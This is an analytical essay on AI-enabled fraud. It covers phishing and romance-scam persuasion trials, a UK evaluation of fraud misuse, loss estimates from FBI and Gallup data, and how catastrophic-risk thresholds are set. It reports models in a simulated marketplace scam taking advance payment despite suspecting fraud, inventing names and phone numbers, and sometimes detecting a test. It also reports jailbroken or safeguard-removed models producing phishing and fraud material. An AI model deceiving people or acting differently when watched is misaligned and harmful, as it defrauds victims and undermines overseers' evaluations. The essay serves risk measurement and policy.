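A much larger trial found that a human expert still did better. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its regular phishing training. For 3,310 of them, small open-weight models read and summarised web search results, then wrote a tailored email. A senior researcher with phishing expertise did the same for another 100 people, with five minutes for research and two for writing. Everyone else got a generic email written by a person or a model.

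| Email | Clicks, Heiding and colleagues | Clicks, Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 12% | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by a model | Not tested | 3.7% |
| Expert-written | 54% (one email for the group) | 24.2% (one email per person) |
| Tailored by a model | 54% | 10.4% |
| Tailored by a model, checked by a person | 56% | Not tested |
| Cost of an AI-tailored email | About 4 cents | About 3 cents |

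(The 10.4% is a share of the emails delivered, like the other German figures. The headline figure of 10.0% in the paper is a share of the emails sent.)

Differences between the two trials could explain their conflicting results. Heiding's tool wrote its emails with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the strongest models of its time, while the German trial used models small enough to run on a single graphics processor. When Czybik and colleagues tried ChatGPT on a few consenting people, it produced better profiles than their own models. Their human expert also tailored each email, which Heiding's did not. Click rates were probably lower overall in the German trial because the university had told its staff a week beforehand to expect a phishing exercise.

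Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI tailoring almost triples the click rate of generic phishing. The true gain may be smaller, because most of the employees who got generic emails had no public information online and so differed from those who got tailored ones. In the small comparison groups of employees who did have public information, generic emails had click rates of 3.3% to 7.6%.

The German trial is more informative about cost than the earlier one. Seven minutes of a person's time at Heiding's Russian wage costs about 64 cents. Dividing cost by click rate gives about $2.60 per click for the human expert and 29 cents for the model. The model was less than half as persuasive, but each click cost about a ninth as much. At the American wage, the human's clicks would have cost nearly $17 each. A person working at the same speed would have needed almost 390 hours to write to all 3,310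 people.

A developer that tested only for expert-level persuasion would have found nothing alarming about these models.

Both trials also tested whether software could catch the emails. The German university let the researchers' messages past its spam filter, so the click rates apply only to emails that reach an inbox. When the researchers tested the university's commercial filters against the attack, the filters flagged 1 of 3,949 emails. Heiding and colleagues used a language model as the detector, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones. But 18 emails are too few to show that it would rarely flag legitimate mail. A detector that wrongly flagged one legitimate email in ten would still have about a 15% chance of flagging none of 18.

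### Age and workplace detail

Policymakers worry most about fraud against older people. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) tested AI-written phishing emails on 108 volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. Each volunteer received one to three emails, 268 in all, and 12 people (11%) clicked a link in at least one.

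The paper calls these people "compromised", but the link only took them to a page explaining the study, and nobody lost money or gave away a password. The researchers also sent no human-written emails for comparison, so their result shows that AI-written phishing can work on older people, but not whether it works better than phishing written by humans. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful.

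One of the twelve, a retired physician aged 85, told the researchers that he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank had declined the payment.

*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) examined what makes a tailored email believable in a September 2026 survey of 180 American workers. The workers gave details of their jobs, and OpenAI's GPT-4o then wrote simulated phishing emails for each of them. At the lowest level of detail, the model was given only the person's place of work. Higher levels added their name and job title, then their responsibilities, and finally a coworker's first name and a shared project. The participants rated 1,436 emails and chose what they would do with each one.

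Participants said they would open the link in 31.9% of emails at the lowest level of detail and 43.0% at the highest. Among the responses that rejected the link, the share that chose to report the email fell from 37% to 28%, while the share that chose simply to delete it rose. Fewer reports could help a scammer almost as much as extra clicks, because the employer has less chance to warn everyone else.

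Wrong details made some participants suspicious. One doubted an email that told them to bring their lesson plans, because they didn't write any. Others noticed that a message had come by email when a colleague would have called or used the company's chat system.

The 43% figure comes from a survey of people who knew that the emails were fake, so it is not an estimate of how many would click at work. The participants had also supplied the details themselves, whereas a scammer would have to find them. The German trial suggests that finding more details is not enough. The employees with the most public information were about half as likely to click on a tailored email as the others. Czybik and colleagues found that their models tended to paraphrase the longer profiles and lose the specific facts that would have made an email convincing. A better model might not have this problem.

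### A week of conversation

Romance-baiting scams depend on weeks of friendly messages, whereas a phishing email can succeed with one click. Gressel and colleagues used interviews to show how much of a scam compound's labour goes into this kind of chat, and also tested whether an AI model could do the work.

In one experiment, each of 22 participants exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. The participants believed both partners were people. One was a university staff member with six hours of training in scammers' methods, and the other was an AI agent with a similar invented life story. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

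The model persuaded 46% of participants and the human 18%, a difference of about six people. Participants also scored the model higher on trust questionnaires. Some briefly suspected they were talking to an AI, but nearly all of them decided it was human.

The model's advantage may have come as much from the attention it gave participants as from its skill with words. Participants sent between 70% and 80% of their messages to it, and one described it as "a very good listener". A model can give each victim that much time, which a worker with dozens of victims cannot do, so replacing workers with a model may make a long scam more persuasive as well as cheaper.

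The comparison has weaknesses, some of which favour the model. The human partners were not professional scammers with months of practice. They recommended a puzzle game app while the model recommended a productivity app, and some people may have preferred the productivity app. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out. Those who stayed had agreed to keep chatting, so the experiment did not test whether a model can win a stranger's attention, which is where many real scams fail.

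Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending someone one's savings. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe the result as a measure of trust that does not predict financial loss. Even so, the model kept up a false identity for a week with people who did not know they were testing it, which earlier studies had not attempted.

### Information is not what scammers lack

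Testing on people is slow, and developers need methods they can repeat for each new model. The most systematic attempt at such a method is *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026), which the UK government's AI Security Institute published in February 2026. It covers romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of chief executives. The researchers divided each crime into six stages, from planning to expansion, and gave 14 models a fixed series of requests. Police and policy experts checked the scenarios and helped write the grading scales.

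Another model then graded 20,088 responses. It gave one score for whether a criminal could use the material and another for whether it offered more than a web search. Of the responses, 88.5% were refusals or contained nothing usable, and 5.6% contained material that was ready to use. Mai and colleagues conclude that current models give fraudsters "relatively minimal uplift" through information, at least without a serious effort to get around their safeguards.

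The second score was less reassuring, since the experts thought about a third of the responses offered more than a search would provide. But the researchers did not test this by measuring what someone could find with a search engine. They tested only text, not cloned voices or fake video. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, which later versions have replaced.

The result is compatible with the daily use of ChatGPT that Gressel's interviewees described. The compounds already had scripts, training courses and experienced managers, so they did not need a model to explain how a scam works. They used ChatGPT for writing and translation, and a test of whether a model reveals useful information barely measures that kind of help.

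Testing whether AI gives people knowledge they lack makes more sense for biological weapons than for fraud. Few people know how to build a biological weapon, whereas fraud takes little secret knowledge but a lot of labour. A developer that adapted its weapons tests for fraud could therefore see a low score and wrongly conclude that its model gives fraudsters little help.

Mai and colleagues also found no clear tendency for larger or newer models to help more. Models with their safeguards removed gave ready-to-use material in 22.5% of responses, and one of these was a small model that would run on ordinary hardware. The scores mix ability with willingness, so they do not show that small models are better at fraud, but they suggest that a law covering only the most advanced models would miss some of the most helpful ones. The emails in the German trial also came from small models. Across the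 simulations and the experiments with people, safeguards stopped some models from taking part in fraud but not others.

### Will a model take the money itself?

All the work described so far concerns how useful a model would be to a criminal. California's and New York's laws count theft by deception only if the model commits it without meaningful human oversight, so for those laws it matters whether an unsupervised model would deceive someone and take the money.

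*I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) comes closest to testing this. Squire, who works for the security company F-Secure, used a common marketplace scam in which the seller offers an item free, asks the buyer to pay for delivery in advance and never delivers. Ten models played a seller of garden furniture, each in 120 conversations with a copy of itself playing the buyer. The buyers ranged from trusting to very wary. No person took part after the opening instructions.

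In 737 of the 1,200 conversations (61%), the models got the buyer to agree to pay in advance, usually by the third exchange. Running both sides of the conversations cost about 2.5 cents per payment, compared with a fee of $35 or $70.

xAI's Grok 4.7 refused every time, while Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, took payment in 99 of its 120 conversations. Claude Opus 5.5 rarely refused, but it took payment in 25 because it usually let the buyer pay when the furniture arrived. Counting only refusals would have rated it about the same as Claude Sonnet 5.5, which never refused and took payment in 78. Squire therefore recommends scoring models on what happens to the other party's money.

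FraudBench, which Wei and colleagues published in 2026, also tests whether models tend towards fraud. As Squire describes it, each scenario is a single exchange with a user, and the score depends on the model's reply rather than on what happens to a victim. OpenAI's MakeMePay measures ability instead. One model plays a con artist and tries to persuade another, which has just received $100, to hand over some of the money. A model's score on this test doesn't show whether it would be willing to run a real scam.

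Testing willingness makes sense under the state laws, since a model that always refuses cannot commit theft, however persuasive it is. But Squire's 61% is not a rate of theft, because the instructions never told the seller that the furniture did not exist or would not arrive. An honest person can give away a table and charge for delivery, and a model that believed it was doing so would not be lying about the delivery.

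The seller's reasoning is better evidence. In 472 conversations, the seller wrote in its reasoning that the exchange might be a scam, and in 133 of those the buyer paid anyway. That is about 11% of all the conversations, and the true figure may be higher because some companies hide their models' reasoning. One of these sellers wrote "I do intend to deliver", although it had no furniture and no way to deliver any.

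Several models acting as sellers also made up a name or telephone number when wary buyers asked who they were dealing with. Kimi invented a telephone number in 16 conversations with the wariest buyer and was paid in all 16.

These results don't show how many people would pay. The buyers were models instructed to want the furniture, and they knew they were in a simulation. Each model also played against itself, so a high score could come from a skilled seller or a gullible buyer. In 90 of the 934 conversations with readable reasoning, the seller suspected a test, which may have made it behave better.

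This scam also falls far short of California's $1 billion threshold. At $70 each, reaching it would take more than 14 million payments, even if a court treated them all as one incident. The model would also have to keep its marketplace accounts open and move the money, neither of which Squire tested. A person chose the scam, set the price and supplied the payment accounts. The experiment shows that several current models will carry out a small deception unsupervised once someone has set it up. It does not show whether they would plan one themselves or could sustain it on a scale that would concern the state.

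### From a click to a theft

None of the studies with people followed a scam through to a real loss. They recorded a click, an installed app or an answer in a survey, and Squire's payments were imaginary. In the invented example at the start, one clicker in fifty lost money. If only one in two hundred did, the takings from 1,000 emails would average $625, and the scammer with a model would make a profit of $425 instead of $2,300. Nobody has measured the share of clickers who lose money to AI-written emails or compared it with the share for human-written ones. The two shares could differ even if the click rates were equal, for example if AI-written emails attracted more people who were just curious.

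Ethics is the main obstacle to measuring how much AI helps a fraudster. Researchers cannot defraud people as an experiment, and even a deceptive email can cause distress. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) notes that testing tailored emails on the people they target raises "substantial ethical concerns", and instead asked participants to judge model-written and real phishing emails.

Another weakness of these trials is that the people they compared with AI were researchers and university staff. Measuring uplift properly would require giving a model to half of a group of working scammers and comparing how much money each half made, which no ethics board would approve.

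Evidence on telephone scams is even less developed. Squire mentions that Fang and colleagues built voice agents in 2024 that carried out common phone scams from start to finish, and that Badhe showed in 2025 that an agent could conduct a full scam call. These results demonstrate that software can complete the steps of a scam. To measure uplift, researchers would have to compare such an agent with a human caller, on people who did not know which was calling.

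Scale is probably the hardest to study. In the German trial, more than 3,000 people received tailored emails, but they all worked for one employer and the emails were guaranteed to get past the spam filter. A criminal who sent three million emails would have to keep finding new targets and new web addresses, while email providers and banks learned to recognise the campaign.

Researchers could run an experiment closer to real theft without taking anyone's own money. A bank could give volunteers $50 each, to keep if they still had it after a month, then let human and AI scammers try to talk them out of it while the bank's usual checks ran. This would measure how often persuasion led to a payment and how many payments the checks caught. Volunteers would still be less careful than people whose own savings are at stake.

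## How much AI-enabled fraud occurs: complaints, surveys and misuse reports

American adults probably lost between $3 billion and $23 billion in 2025 to scams in which the scammer used AI for at least part of the work. Nobody measures these losses directly, so the range is an estimate based on complaints to the FBI, a survey of victims and several assumptions. Scammers might have stolen much of the money without AI.

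### Complaints that mention AI

In 2025 the FBI's complaint centre, IC3, began tracking complaints that refer to artificial intelligence. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 22,364 of them, about 2% of the 1,008,597 complaints received. They account for about 4% of the $20.877 billion in reported losses.

| | Complaints mentioning AI | All other complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 22,364 | 986,233 |
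| Losses | $893 million | $19.98 billion |
| Average loss | $39,900 | $20,300 |
| Average loss, investment fraud | $145,100 | $116,800 |
| Average loss, everything else | $14,500 | $13,000 |

The average loss is about twice as high when the complaint mentions AI, mostly because a larger share of these complaints concern investment fraud, which is very costly with or without AI. Investment fraud makes up 19% of the complaints that mention AI and 7% of the others. If both groups had the same share of investment fraud, the average loss in the AI group would be only about 16% higher. Even that difference may have nothing to do with AI, because people who lose more money may write longer complaints, which gives them more chances to mention it.

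IC3 labels a complaint "AI Related" if it mentions AI, without requiring confirmation that the criminal used it. A complaint from someone who put money into a fake platform that promised profits from an AI trading program could therefore get the label even if a person wrote every message. The label also covers some crimes other than fraud, such as harassment, though these add little to the losses.

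Undercounting is probably the larger error, because many victims cannot tell that a scammer used AI. The FBI notes that complaints mentioning AI account for $632 million of more than $8 billion in investment losses, and concludes that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. That may well be true, but the figures would look the same if most investment scammers did not use AI. Telling these explanations apart requires evidence that does not depend on what victims notice.

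### AI-written email

Researchers from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the email security company Barracuda looked for AI-generated text in emails. According to Columbia Engineering, they found that AI models had generated 51% of the spam in their data by April 2025, and about 14% of the business email compromise messages.

The main difficulty was telling whether a person or a model had written an email. People almost certainly wrote any email sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the researchers used those emails to measure how often their detectors mislabeled human writing as AI-written. They also tested the detectors on emails they had generated with models. They then ran three detectors on hundreds of thousands of malicious emails that Barracuda had caught, and all three showed a steady rise in AI-written emails after ChatGPT's release. The percentages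 come from the most precise detector and are meant as minimums.

The study covers only emails that Barracuda detected, so it would miss any good enough to get past its systems. Most recipients were in countries where English is widely spoken, according to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025). The 51% figure is less relevant to fraud than it sounds, because a lot of spam is unwanted advertising. The 14% figure is more useful, since business email compromise is always an attempt to steal from a company.

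Hao, the study's lead author, said attackers mainly used AI to reduce typos and grammatical errors "rather than altering attack strategies". Barracuda adds that attackers also seem to test different wordings to see which get past filters and attract more clicks.

Only 135 of the FBI's 24,768 complaints about business email compromise mention AI, or about one in 180, whereas models wrote about one in seven of the emails in the study. If victims always noticed and reported AI, AI-written emails would have to succeed about 30 times less often than the others to explain the difference. That is very unlikely, since models and people did about equally well at generic phishing in the trial by Czybik and colleagues. Most victims probably could not tell that AI was used, and an employee who pays a well-written false invoice has no particular reason to mention AI to the FBI.

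### Asking victims directly

Victims mention AI more often when someone asks them about it. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) gives the full results of the survey behind the $68 billion estimate of Americans' losses. Banks, telephone companies and technology companies brought together by the Stop Scams Alliance funded the survey. Gallup asked people whose household had lost money to a scam in 2025 whether the scam included each feature on a list, and 12% said yes to "AI or a deepfake".

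The 12% figure is a share of scams, not of the money lost. It comes from 472 people, some of whom were describing a scam on someone else in their household, and has a sampling error of roughly three percentage points either way. Gallup warns that victims may find AI hard to detect. Victims could also mistake a human impostor's voice for AI.

The $68 billion total is very uncertain. Gallup multiplied the share of adults who said they had personally been scammed (5.8%) by the adult population (267 million) and by their average loss ($4,371). A few very large losses strongly affect that average, so Gallup's 95% confidence interval for the total runs from $33 billion to $114 billion. The true figure may be higher, because Gallup asked only about each household's most costly scam and left out losses by children. It also did not try to measure business losses.

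### Scaling up from complaints

The most widely available dollar figure for AI-enabled fraud is $6.3 billion, from the July 2026 update of the Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026). The federation multiplied the $893 million in losses from the FBI's AI-related complaints by 7.1. The multiplier comes from a 2017 government survey, in which about 14% of fraud victims had reported the crime to law enforcement. The federation reasoned that if one victim in seven reports the crime, true losses are about seven times reported losses.

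But that holds only if people who report lose the same amount on average as people who don't. Gallup found that victims reported 3% of scams under $125 and 20% of scams of $2,000 or more to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or federal law enforcement. Complaints therefore cover a larger share of the money lost than of the victims. Gallup's $68 billion is about four times the $16 billion in losses reported to the FTC, even though victims reported only 13% of scams to the FTC or federal law enforcement. A multiplier of four would reduce the federation's estimate to about $3.6 billion.

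The multiplier could also be too low. The 14% covers reports to any law enforcement agency, and fewer victims may report to IC3. The federation notes that some studies found reporting rates of 4% to 5%, which would imply multiplying by 20 to 25.

The multiplier, whatever its correct value, adjusts for victims who did not file a complaint, but not for those who filed one without realising that AI was involved. The federation's press release, *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), could also mislead readers by saying that AI-enabled fraud "added another $6.3 billion". The $148 billion already includes that amount, because the FBI's total includes the complaints that mention AI.

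### What criminals tell one another

Criminals know whether they use AI, although they may exaggerate or keep quiet about it. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched an archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels for terms such as "GPT" and "Claude". They found 97,895 relevant discussions that began between November 2022 and December 2025. They used software to sort these by topic and analysed about 3,200 closely. They later added discussions up to July 2026.

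AI had made the most difference to schemes that earned very little per victim or customer and already depended on automation. These included junk websites that made money from advertising, social media bots and some romance scams. Romance scammers used AI to talk to more people at once, to produce more realistic material for a few chosen targets, and to get fake accounts past identity checks. One scammer described using a cloned voice to answer messages in real time. But forum members' discussions of deepfakes in corporate fraud were mostly about news reports.

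From January 2026, many forum members started using Claude for programming, mainly for tasks that any business might need. They often complained that they had finished a project with AI but could not make money from it.

Some scammers also thought AI was hurting their business. They said that people had become more suspicious of automated conversations, and that some potential victims of romance scams were turning to chatbots instead. A few advised going back to real human contact and charging more for it. If these scammers are right, the number of scam messages could grow much faster than the amount stolen.

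This research cannot show how many people lost money. It deliberately focuses on the low-level underground rather than organised crime groups, so its results do not conflict with Gressel and colleagues' finding that ChatGPT was used daily in scam compounds. Scammers also have good reason not to post about a profitable new method. Hughes and colleagues reply that people who sell criminal tools would want to advertise real gains from AI, and they found little sign of this outside schemes that were already automated.

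### Accounts that AI companies close

OpenAI and Anthropic can see what scammers ask their models to do. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network the company banned after a tip from WhatsApp. The network was probably based around Poipet, a Cambodian city known for scam compounds. Its members used ChatGPT to translate messages to targets, invent investment experts and police officers, and forge passports and legal notices. They also used it to run the compound, for example to keep records of workers' debts and disciplinary fines.

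OpenAI estimated from the scammers' messages that they may have been in contact with hundreds of targets. Some messages mentioned individual victims losing thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify this and does not know how much the network stole in total.

The company reports also give some idea of how much of their work scammers have automated. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Cambodian network that posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia. Some of its staff typed requests into ChatGPT by hand, while an automated chatbot also talked to targets. OpenAI called this combination unusual. A few months earlier, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had reported that the criminals OpenAI banned were adding AI to their existing methods rather than designing new ones around it. In August 2025, Anthropic reported a romance scam bot that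 ran on AI models (Anthropic, 2025).

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations, including scams and fraud, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that the scam cases involved Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, and none involved Anthropic's most powerful classes, Fable and Mythos. This suggests that cheaper models are enough for scammers, but the published cases are too few to establish this. Price or limited access may also have kept scammers from using the stronger models.

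None of these reports can show how common AI-enabled fraud is, because the companies choose which cases to publish. Even a full count of closed accounts would be of limited help, because it would rise if a company looked harder and because one gang can open many accounts. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) summarises Anthropic's published analysis of 832 accounts that it banned in the year to March 2026. Anthropic banned those accounts for malicious cyber activity, so the figure is not a count of scammers.

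Each company also sees only part of what a criminal does. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that one operation may use different models at different stages, along with ordinary websites and social media accounts. The reports also miss any use of open-weight models that gangs run themselves.

### A rough range for AI-linked losses

These sources support several estimates of how much American adults lost in 2025 to scams that involved AI. All but one start from Gallup's total of $68 billion.

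| Assumption | Calculation | AI-linked losses |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of all losses is the same as its share of losses reported to the FBI | 4.3% of $68 billion | $2.9 billion |
| Reported losses are one-seventh of true losses, as the Consumer Federation assumes | $893 million × 7.1 | $6.3 billion |
| Victims in Gallup's survey were right about AI, and those scams cost the same as others | 12% of $68 billion | $8.2 billion |
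| Victims were right about AI, and those scams cost twice as much as others | 21.4% of $68 billion | $14.6 billion |
| Scammers used AI in every cryptocurrency investment scam and in no others | 34% of $68 billion | $23 billion |

The last estimate is meant to include fraud in which victims did not notice the AI. The FBI reports $7.2 billion in losses from cryptocurrency investment fraud, about 34% of all losses reported to IC3, and attributes these scams largely to organised groups in Southeast Asia. This estimate depends on two assumptions. The first is that all such groups use AI as routinely as the compounds that Gressel and colleagues studied. The second is that cryptocurrency investment fraud makes up the same share of Gallup's total as it does of the FBI's total, which also includes business losses.

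The true figure is more likely to be in the upper part of the range than near $3 billion, because the lowest estimate leaves out nearly all the AI-written text that victims thought a person had written. It could also exceed $23 billion, since scammers use AI in other kinds of fraud too. Replacing Gallup's $68 billion estimate with the ends of its confidence interval widens the range to between $1.4 billion and $39 billion.

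### Losses that AI caused

AI-linked losses can overstate AI's marginal risk, because a scammer who used ChatGPT only to correct his grammar might have stolen just as much without it.

If AI increased the takings of the scams that used it by 10%, it would account for $10 of every $110 stolen, or one-eleventh. For the range of $3 billion to $23 billion, that share is between $0.3 billion and $2 billion. If AI increased takings by 50%, it would account for a third of the losses, or between $1 billion and $8 billion. These percentages are only examples, because nobody has measured the real increase.

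The trend in total losses is also inconclusive about AI's effect on fraud. Losses reported to IC3 grew by 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT was released, then by 21% in 2023, 33% in 2024 and 26% in 2025. This makes it hard to argue that chatbots set off the rise in online fraud. However, growth in the earlier years may have been unusually fast because the pandemic had pushed much of daily life online. In dollars, losses rose most in 2024 and 2025, by more than $4 billion each year.

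AI also prevents some fraud losses, and a full account would subtract them. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. The estimate relies on OpenAI's internal data and compares numbers of uses, not amounts of money. A person who asks about a suspicious text message may avoid losing a few hundred dollars, or might not have replied anyway, while a scammer can translate one message and send it to hundreds of people.

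## How the choice of measure decides what counts as catastrophic

Two people could agree on every figure for AI-enabled fraud and still disagree about whether it is catastrophic, because they might compare different figures with the threshold. They have to choose whether to measure single incidents or a year's total, and whether to measure money, deaths or harms without a price. They also have to decide whether to count all fraud that involves AI or only the part that AI adds, and whether to rank risks by expected loss or by the worst possible outcome.

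In an invented case, criminals use AI in frauds that take $20 billion in a year. Without AI, they would have taken $15 billion, so AI adds $5 billion. The largest single scheme takes $300 million, and nobody dies. A law sets its threshold at $10 billion or 1,000 deaths.

| What the law counts | Figure | Catastrophic? |
|---|---|---|
| A year's losses from all fraud involving AI | $20 billion | Yes |
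| A year's losses that AI added | $5 billion | No |
| Losses from the largest single scheme | $300 million | No |
| Deaths | None | No |

A threshold of $1 billion, like California's, would also let in the $5 billion that AI added, but still not the largest scheme.

### One incident or a year's total

Cybercrime looks far more damaging when its cost is counted by the year than by the attack. In *Global Cybercrime Damages*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. They put the cost of WannaCry, a famous computer worm that spread around the world in 2017, at no more than about $10 billion. On these figures, a year of cybercrime, most of it unremarkable, costs at least fifty times as much as WannaCry.

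Their total includes online fraud as well as hacking, partly because hacks often harm the public through fraud. Thieves break into a company to steal customers' details, and other criminals use them to defraud those customers. A definition that counts the break-in but not the fraud that follows leaves out much of the damage.

Lukosiute and colleagues observe that company frameworks usually focus on discrete, large events. They think the European Code of Practice may be more flexible, since its wording on large-scale cyberattacks could cover a model that helps criminals carry out many small attacks. That reading would still leave out scams that involve no attack on a computer.

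When losses are added together over time, any steady harm will eventually pass any threshold. If AI adds $5 billion a year to fraud losses, the total reaches $10 billion in two years. A definition that adds losses therefore has to fix a period, and a year is a convention with no special connection to severity. A single-incident rule has a better rationale than its critics sometimes acknowledge, because hospitals and financial markets can fail when harm arrives all at once, and $10 billion in scam losses spread over a year does not have that effect.

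The definition also has to specify which models to count when adding up losses. In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) criticised the first version of Anthropic's safety policy for assessing models one at a time, since several models could each stay below a threshold but exceed it together. If four developers' models each added $5 billion in fraud, the total would be $20 billion, twice the threshold in the example, though no single model would reach that threshold.

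### Money, deaths and harms without a price

Fraud causes large financial losses but few deaths, so whether it counts as catastrophic depends almost entirely on how a definition treats financial loss. Some definitions don't include financial loss at all. Chin's examples of catastrophic harm are several million deaths and severe disruption to the global social and political order, and no amount of theft would match the first. His six catastrophic risks include cyber offence but not fraud. However, he chose three of the six, including cyber offence, because leading developers already test for them, so his list is not independent evidence that developers are testing for the right things.

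A definition that sets thresholds for both deaths and money implies an exchange rate between them. California's law pairs 50 deaths with $1 billion, or $20 million per death. In their survey of experts, Saeri and colleagues pair one million deaths with $100 billion, or $100,000 per death. Nobody proposed either figure as the value of a life, but the ratio strongly affects whether fraud counts as catastrophic. At California's ratio, a million deaths would equate to $20 trillion, which is more than any plausible wave of fraud could cost.

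Kasirzadeh objects that companies have not rigorously justified such numbers, and that a company could argue for a higher threshold to put its model in a lower risk class. She wants international groups of economists, ethicists, AI researchers and others to work out thresholds and publish their reasons. The Anthropic policy she examined defined catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The current version sets no number. This avoids an arbitrary line but gives outsiders no definite threshold for checking a decision about fraud.

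Some of fraud's effects are hard to value in money. Lukosiute and colleagues leave out the erosion of trust in digital systems and people's reluctance to bank online, because estimates of such costs rely heavily on subjective judgment. That is sensible in a report that aims for a defensible total, but a regulator who took that total as the whole harm would be counting lost trust as zero. If lost trust were counted without a number, however, anyone could call fraud catastrophic and nobody could prove them wrong.

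### All the harm, or only what AI adds

Anthropic's first policy counted a disaster only if a model directly caused it and the disaster "wouldn't have occurred without it". This is a strict version of the marginal-risk test, and most fraud would fail it. The opposite approach counts every fraud in which the criminal used AI. In a comment on *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*, an online summary of the work by Saeri and colleagues, one reader asked how much the experts' probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk. The reader suggested that if the answer was "not much", AI might simply have become associated with dangers that already existed. Fraud could easily become associated with AI in this way.

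Lukosiute and colleagues propose estimating the damage AI adds by multiplying the existing damage by the percentage increase due to AI. With $500 billion in existing damage, an increase of 20% would add $100 billion, an amount some companies treat as a reason for stronger safeguards. An increase of 2% would add $10 billion, and 0.2% would add $1 billion. Reaching OpenAI's threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars would take an increase of at least 40%.

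These percentages apply to all cybercrime, including hacking and about $100 billion of spending on defence. Individuals' direct losses, the part closest to consumer fraud, come to about $200 billion. AI would have to increase those by half to add $100 billion. (Gallup's estimate of American scam losses, scaled up to the world economy in the same way, gives about $260 billion, so the two sources roughly agree.)

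A 20% rise in losses can come from small increases in several factors, because their effects multiply. If AI raised the number of attacks, their success rate and the wealth of the victims (the three kinds of uplift in SaferAI's *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*) by 6.3% each, losses would rise by 20%.

The $500 billion estimate of existing damage is very uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. AI would have to double cybercrime damage to add $100 billion if the true figure is at the bottom of that range, but increase it by only 10% if the figure is at the top.

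Much of the uncertainty comes from a few assumptions. For losses to businesses, Lukosiute and colleagues started with British survey data on the cost of each firm's most disruptive incident. They tripled that figure to allow for other incidents, a choice they call a subjective judgement, and then scaled it up to the world economy to get about $200 billion. The estimate would have been about $60 billion if they had counted only the worst incident, and more than $1 trillion if they had assumed that all of the roughly 20 attacks a year on an average affected firm were equally bad.

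An extra $10 billion from AI could not be detected in a total this uncertain, and Lukosiute and colleagues accept that the data cannot show AI's contribution directly. A law that counted only the harm AI added would therefore have to rely on modelled estimates even after the harm had happened, and developers and regulators could argue about those estimates for years.

Models of rarer attacks have a different weakness, which is that they have few past cases to draw on. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* estimates the risk from programs that spread by themselves and destroy data. It combines attackers' capability, their willingness to attack and the resulting damage, using past cases and a pilot survey of security experts and skilled forecasters. In one scenario, AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop the rare software exploits that such a worm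 needs. Destructive worms on that scale are so uncommon that AI could plausibly be responsible for most of the added damage, but the total is hard to estimate. Analysts of fraud have far more cases to work from, but find it much harder to determine AI's share.

Anyone choosing a measure also has to decide whether to subtract the crime that AI prevents. Lukosiute and colleagues think AI's net effect on cybercrime could be positive. A government might care most about that net effect when it sets national policy. It could still refuse to let a developer offset the scams its model assists against those a bank's AI catches, because better safeguards on the model might reduce the assisted scams without affecting the bank's detection.

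### Expected loss or worst case

Expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. Saeri and colleagues explain that ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, advises organisations to rank risks by expected loss and divide their efforts accordingly.

Suppose AI adds $5 billion a year in fraud losses and could also cause a rare disaster costing $1 trillion. If the disaster has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, its expected cost is $1 billion a year, one-fifth that of fraud. If the chance is 1%, its expected cost is $10 billion a year, twice that of fraud. The two are equal at 0.5%, or one disaster every 200 years on average.

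Nobody knows the probability of an unprecedented disaster that precisely. A decade without one would hardly help to distinguish a yearly chance of 1% from one of 0.1%, because such a decade would be 90% likely in the first case and 99% likely in the second. The amount of added fraud is uncertain too. Assuming AI raised scammers' takings in the United States by 10% to 50%, it added between $0.3 billion and $8 billion, and the ranking would change at a probability somewhere between 0.03% and 0.8%.

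Some risk managers would rank the disaster above the fraud even if its probability were only 0.1%. Expected loss treats $1 billion a year for a thousand years as equal to $1 trillion at once, but a country can pay the first out of its income, while the second might bankrupt insurers and banks and cause further losses. Households reason similarly when they buy fire insurance that costs more than the average payout. The $1 trillion estimate could also be wrong, and it could be too low by much more than it could be too high. If the disaster cost $10 trillion, a 0.1% chance of it would have twice the expected cost of the fraud.

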